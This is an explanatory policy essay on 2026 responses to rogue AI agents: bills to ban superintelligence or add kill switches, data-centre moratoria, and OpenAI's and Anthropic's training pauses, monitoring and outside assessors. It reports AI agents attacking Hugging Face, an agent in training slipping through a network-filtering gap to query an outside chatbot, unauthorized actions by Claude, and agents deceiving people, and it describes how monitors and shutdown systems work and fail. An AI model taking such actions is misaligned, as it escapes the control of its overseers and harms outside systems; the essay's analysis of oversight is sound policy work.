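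The administration reportedly finished the framework for early access in August but did not publish it. In November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So developers risk losing a product if they fail a test whose standards the public can't examine. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

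### What Trump rejected in September

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed the existential threat from AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump also claimed tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei. At the UN, Trump compared people who fear AI with those who had warned about global warming, and refused to "stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the industrial revolution.

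Trump rejected calls for international regulation but said that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His June order had already directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution could deter criminals, but it is a poor remedy for rogue AI because federal hacking law generally requires intent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, nobody at the company had told them to do so.

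The administration takes some AI dangers seriously. In the spring Scott Bessent said the "ultimate threat" was that someone might use AI and biological data to stumble on something ten times worse than Covid. He added that losing the AI race would mean "game over". These statements suggest the administration sees misuse as a serious problem and loss of control as remote or imaginary, and the July attack did not visibly change that view.

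### The Sanders–Casar bill

The incidents have had a more explicit effect in Congress. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

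In its announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office gives the July attack as a main reason for the proposed ban. The office also complains that AI companies promised to stop if their models became unsafe but have not backed up that promise with action.

The announcement's account of the attack is broadly accurate, but two of its other claims go too far. The sponsors say that models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all escaped human control, but in Anthropic's cases an outside partner had left the internet connection open by mistake. They also say the use of AI to create new viruses shows that it could help to make weapons capable of killing tens of millions of people, but what an expert laboratory can make with AI is weak evidence of what a terrorist could make.

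The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

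The ban depends on what a system can do and ignores how much compute went into it. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways:

- A system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- A system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

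The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A system that merely matched people across many tasks would qualify, and Greg Brockman has said that Astra might already be powerful enough to count as AGI. The second definition is closer to what MIRI fears, but nobody has a reliable test for it.

Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. METR has found that agents already deceive people routinely, and Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as capable of helping with existing chemical or biological weapons, so a strict reading of the ban could cover models that companies already sell. Casar insists that the bill would not pause all AI. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the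 removal of dangerous abilities, which might let a developer fix a model instead of withdrawing it. The ban's scope would depend largely on how the department interpreted these terms.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

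Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would tell the government to seek one, but the ban and pause at home would not depend on it. MIRI's argument implies that someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone can accept the risk of pausing alone. People who mainly fear a Chinese lead would want the agreement first. Representative Ro Khanna asked for something more limited during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

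### Kill switches

The July attack also led Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control over shutdowns with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill when Kennedy introduced it in September.

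According to Stan, California governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September directing the state to work towards an emergency shutdown for frontier models, with regular tests.

Two days later, an incident at OpenAI showed why regular checks matter. An agent in training found a gap in the company's network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitors raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand. OpenAI already had the authority and the means to stop the agent, so a government order would not have helped much, but a rehearsal might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop.

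In July, OpenAI's staff did not realise what the agents were doing until well after the attack had begun, so a minister with a kill switch would not have known to use it either. Experts also point out that companies run large models across many data centres built to keep working when one part fails, and that a developer may not control all of them. A kill switch is therefore most useful when the developer has good monitoring and the model is closed, since it cannot stop downloaded copies.

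### Moratoria and ballot measures

In March 2026, before he proposed banning superintelligence, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in promoting it. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed new laws on AI. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

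The bill's stated reasons mostly concern AI itself. Of its 16 findings, 15 quote or describe warnings about jobs, surveillance and extinction; ambitions to automate work; or calls for regulation and a pause. The other is about Meta's data centre in Louisiana, which, according to that finding, will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

Congress would have to meet three kinds of condition before construction could resume:

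- The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release.
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and local communities would have to be able to reject them.

None of these sets a limit on compute. Once the laws were in place, companies that met the conditions could build sites of any size. The sponsors say a moratorium would buy time for strong federal safeguards, Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Transformer quotes the political organiser Aaron Regunberg, who calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI. Companies are spending more than $700 billion a year on expansion, so a moratorium would give them a strong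 reason to bargain.

Holly Buck replies that a moratorium would change where AI development happens and who has access to AI, without halting development. The bill partly addresses this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would make it hard to move an American project abroad, but it would also cut off most US allies and would not stop China from using its own chips. Existing sites could also keep running, and the five largest already have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, more than enough to train new frontier models.

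The sponsors' appeal to industry leaders is also less persuasive than it looks. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Demis Hassabis and Amodei in support of slowing down, but both supported it only if other countries did the same.

States have been cautious. In spring 2026, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed what would have been the nation's first data-centre moratorium. Giella reports that some states and towns have paused approvals while officials learn more about the sites' uses and effects.

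Voters went further in November. Giella counts 47 ballot measures restricting data centres, 46 of which passed. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states, where the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The six additional measures in Giella's count, all of which passed, could reflect later results or a broader definition of a data-centre measure, but neither outlet's figures show which.

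Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists opponents' complaints as utility bills, water use and air pollution. The results do not show that voters were trying to stop rogue AI. A local restriction keeps these problems out of a town, but it does very little about a dangerous model, which a company can train in another county and offer to the same town over the internet.

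Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, with nearly half of Americans strongly opposed. A Politico poll found that about two in three see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If both figures describe the same population, at least 37% of Americans must hold both views. But about 47% would hold both even if the two opinions were unrelated, so the overlap is not evidence that fear of AI causes opposition to data centres.

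Pollsters could learn more by asking opponents whether they would accept a site that paid for its own power, used little water and made no noise. Those who still refused would be more likely to object to AI itself. Without such a poll, the best evidence of opponents' motives is their complaints, which are mainly about local problems. Sanders nevertheless told the Senate that the votes sent "an unmistakable message" and urged Congress to act on AI. Votes against local data centres may therefore help a campaign against superintelligence, whether or not the voters intended that.

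### The United Nations, Europe and China

France organised a session of the UN Security Council on 23 September to discuss the malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models. The scheduled speakers included Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Secretary-General António Guterres had told the General Assembly the day before that AI agents were "going rogue". He wanted the leading countries to share information about new dangers and help create an international framework for managing them.

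Before the Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures because AI might outpace people's ability to control it. The United States and China did not join them. Those two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers, and each can veto a Security Council resolution, so the call has little force without them.

European governments are meanwhile trying to build more computing capacity. At a meeting in Dublin in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. She also estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's report on the meeting, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity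 of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026) reports that the EU's envoy for industrial AI has since proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are consistent with its AI Act, which does not limit how much compute developers use. European leaders can want safer models and still fear depending on American data centres. The gigafactories are also small by American standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend about €30 billion every two to three weeks.

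China has also combined building computing infrastructure with controlling AI releases. It has planned national computing hubs since 2022. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. These rules are mainly about political content, but they give the Chinese government formal power over releases, which the US government has had to improvise.

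China did not join the European-led call, but in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials published that September includes loss of control among the risks. Neither the proposal nor the framework commits China to slow its developers. Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI during Xi's visit in September, and the Security Council had invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements.

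### Releases before construction

The table shows what the main American measures would restrict.

| Measure | Main stated reason | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting order, July 2025 | Technological leadership | Nothing; it speeds up large sites | Signed |
| Early-access order, June 2026 | Hacking ability | Nothing by law | Framework finished but unpublished |
| Commerce Department letter | Misuse by foreign military intelligence | Use of two models | Lifted after 18 days |
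| AI Kill Switch Act | The July attack | Systems already running | Proposed |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Recent incidents and future capability | Development and release | Proposed |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | AI's dangers and effect on jobs | Construction | Proposed |
| Local ballot measures | Bills, water and pollution | Construction | Nearly all passed |

National governments have so far treated AI's dangers as a reason to control model releases, while still encouraging data centre construction. These policies are compatible if the main worry is misuse, because a government can keep a dangerous model from criminals while its developer builds another data centre. They are less suited to loss of control, because AI agents can do harm before there is a release for the US government to control, as they did in July.

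Local voters are the main outside check on data center construction, but they can only move or delay a site, and most of them seem to have acted for reasons other than rogue or malicious AI. California and the EU require developers to assess and report some risks before release. Otherwise, companies still have almost complete control over training frontier models and running them internally.

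## How the arguments have moved AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their training twice in the second half of 2026. The companies lost time and money as a result, but each decision affected only particular kinds of work, and other research continued. No company appears to have slowed data centre construction for the same reason.

| Company | Period in 2026 | What stopped | What went on |
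|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Some training of unreleased models | Other training |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
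| Anthropic | From November until January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its first pause in development over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability.

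The evidence about Astra made a written rule relevant. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards, so they had considerable freedom to decide what to stop and for how long.

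The interruption lasted longer than two weeks for some of the most important work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause. Many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

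The second pause followed the September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as saying that the company had stopped "all inference" for its most capable models. This halt was broader than the first, because models need inference to practise tasks or take tests. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own system again to look for others. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

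Kahn concludes that the security improvements announced in August were insufficient. That is a fair judgment of the isolation, although OpenAI's monitors did notice the September incident within minutes. A pause only helps if the company finds the right faults during it, and the first pause missed at least one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), called the summer's pauses a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns across all the leading companies that outsiders could verify.

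### What monitoring costs

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in August. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

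OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents adds 20% to the inference compute those agents use. For every 100 chips running monitored agents, it needs another 20 for monitoring, which is one sixth of the combined total. If the company had no spare chips, it would have to run about 17% fewer of these agents.

This is a substantial amount of compute, but the buildout can supply it quickly. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it grows by 20% in eight to nine weeks. A company that wanted to monitor its agents thoroughly would not have to slow down for long. It could also use the new capacity to run more agents instead of monitoring them more, so the size of a company's compute budget is weak evidence of how carefully the company uses it.

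### Safety reviews and a faster stop

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those already used for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

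OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies this approach to three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

The review before staff use is especially relevant to loss of control. During research, OpenAI keeps a model offline and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. It would then have much more opportunity to interfere with OpenAI's own systems, and the company would be relying more on the model's good behaviour.

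OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞, compared with the two and a half hours that staff needed in September. The system withdraws permission to run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. The remaining delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If the central system itself fails, the models also stop.

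At 50 tokens a second, an agent would produce about 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours but only 1,750 in 35 seconds. The shorter time is a large improvement for incidents like September's, in which staff knew what was happening. It would have helped much less in July, when for days nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

The main weakness of the reviews is that OpenAI judges its own evidence. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but nobody outside the company can refuse permission to continue. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promises on OpenAI's behalf to slow or stop work on systems the company can't sufficiently safeguard. The two pauses make that promise more credible, though both followed an incident. It would be more credible still if OpenAI stopped a valuable training run because the safety case was weak,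 before anything had gone wrong.

### Anthropic's promises and its pauses

Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and adopted more flexible responses. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

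The new policy kept evaluations, public commitments and published plans for improving safety. But The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that the change exposes a basic problem with company promises: a company can change its own rule once competition makes following it a disadvantage.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after the summer's incidents. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security as well as faults in the models. According to Nolan, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and it now blocks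 most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

On 30 November Amodei announced three further steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It describes this as an experiment.

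*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the training delay. Amodei may extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The release pause described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) mainly protects the public from misuse. It does not stop Anthropic from training a model or using it internally, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

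Anthropic has slowed down more since it dropped its promise than while the promise was in force. This is some evidence that the old rule was not essential. But a binding rule matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, for example when a rival is about to overtake it. Six weeks is a considerable delay in a close race, but Anthropic chose the length itself and could end the delay at any time.

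Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision would help settle this.

### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

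Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. An example with invented figures shows how it could make up most of the six weeks by doing so.

1. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days. If training methods improve threefold a year, they improve by about 13% in six weeks.
2. With those better methods, the run reaches the same capability in about 79 days. It finishes 31 days late instead of 42.
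3. During those 31 days, researchers still have the company's existing models to help them. Suppose the new model would have made research 10% faster. Having it a month late then costs about three days' worth of research.

The chips reserved for pretraining can also run other experiments in the meantime, which would reduce the loss further.

If the delayed model were itself the dangerous one, the danger would arrive about a month later, and Anthropic would have had six more weeks to protect that model's weights and improve its alignment. Two or three days is a reasonable measure of how much time the delay gives everyone else, but it leaves out the value of those improvements, which were the stated purpose of the delay.

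By the same reasoning, a delay that barely slows research also takes little from the American lead over China. If research falls behind by only two or three days, the United States loses about 1% of that lead, compared with the eighth to a quarter it would lose in a complete six-week halt.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, and each delay slows the research that produces the next model. The table compares Lifland's estimates with those in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

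| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
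| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The group had also estimated from its modelling that this year's acceleration at Anthropic had less than a 4% chance of happening, which is another reason not to take the exact numbers too seriously. Lifland also assumes that a company maintains the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

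Even so, the estimated delays are far shorter than Amodei wants. He has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait is estimated to provide about a third of a year. He proposes that the law require waits of 60–90 days at first and allow an agency to lengthen them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait on its own. He thinks a company at risk of destroying the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

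Lifland would rather have a full pause and a treaty, and he also prefers limits on the compute that companies use for research. Such limits would affect the work that would continue during a pretraining delay.

### Google, Meta and the data centres

By Nolan's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a safety pause as of the beginning of September. Google DeepMind and Meta have shown no public sign of a comparable pause since. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that on the day Amodei's September call to slow down appeared, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed with it. Agreeing required little of them, because Amodei was asking for a slowdown that would apply to everyone.

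Meta has made some progress by other measures, rising from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The ranking covers matters such as governance and risk assessment, so it is only indirect evidence of what Meta does with its compute.

Most of the companies that have paused training do not decide how much data centre capacity to build. Google and Meta own huge data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use. If Anthropic delays a model, Amazon can still finish its site in Indiana.

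No leading company appears to have cancelled or delayed a data centre for safety reasons, or made one conditional on safety progress. The pauses all concerned training, testing or release. In October, after both of OpenAI's pauses, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still told investors to expect more than $700 billion of capital expenditure for the year.

This is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want, which is to limit how quickly models improve. They also say more chips are useful in the meantime for defence, monitoring and serving customers. A site takes about two years to build, so stopping construction would be a slow and imprecise response to a fault in a model now in training.

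But the buildout makes a long pause harder. At $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, leaving a site the size of Colossus 2 idle would waste about $108 million a day. A company that paused only one kind of training could avoid most of that loss by using the chips for other work. Pausing nearly everything would cost much more, and the cost rises with each additional site. A company that expected to need such a pause could negotiate contracts that let it postpone taking new capacity, which would be a good sign that it had planned for the long pause it promised.

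### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outsiders check what they do. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as employees, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

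OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may ease Karpf's worry that evaluators will apply for jobs at the companies they assess.

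The choice of assessors is mildly reassuring. According to Kahn, Transluce had reported in September that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it, but two months later it accepted Transluce as an assessor.

People with this kind of access could check things that outsiders can't, such as whether Anthropic really gave up six weeks of pretraining and whether OpenAI's monitors cover every job they are supposed to. But they can't order either company to stop. METR works inside both companies, which helps it compare them, but also means that its mistakes, or its need to stay on good terms with them, could affect what the public learns about both.

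The arrangements are voluntary too. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry, and he wants a law to require them. OpenAI also says it wants mandatory national safety rules. Lehane writes that the company has supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill, but this conflicts with Alex Bores's account of its lobbying there. Lehane also announced support for four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. This suggests OpenAI's position has changed, so Bores and Lehane may partly be describing different periods.

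### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a group of well-known critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

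Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Nate Soares, who wants to ban superintelligence; Gary Marcus, who doubts that current methods will produce it; and Guillaume Verdon, better known as the accelerationist Beff Jezos (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). People with such different views can't all be objecting to the same danger, but they share a belief that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved. Some also work for other AI companies, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

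Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later. The timing drew attention but did not visibly hurt the initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion and was the largest ever.

The charge about racing is largely accurate. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to stay at the frontier, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The charge that Anthropic quietly dropped its safety pledges is half right. It dropped its promise to pause, but a board member wrote about the change and an executive explained it to *Time*.

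In an essay twelve days later, Amodei answers the main charge in substance. He denies that leading by example means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical argument for continuing. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does so instead. By stopping alone, it would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic's opinion of itself, and each of its rivals could make the same calculation in its own favor.

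Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without being in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic could slow down somewhat and still set an example. This is a stronger objection than the demand to stop completely, because slowing down would require much less sacrifice and would not remove Anthropic's influence.

Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose safety index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in July. That grade is compatible with the statement, because the index compares companies with one another and does not establish that even the best is safe enough.
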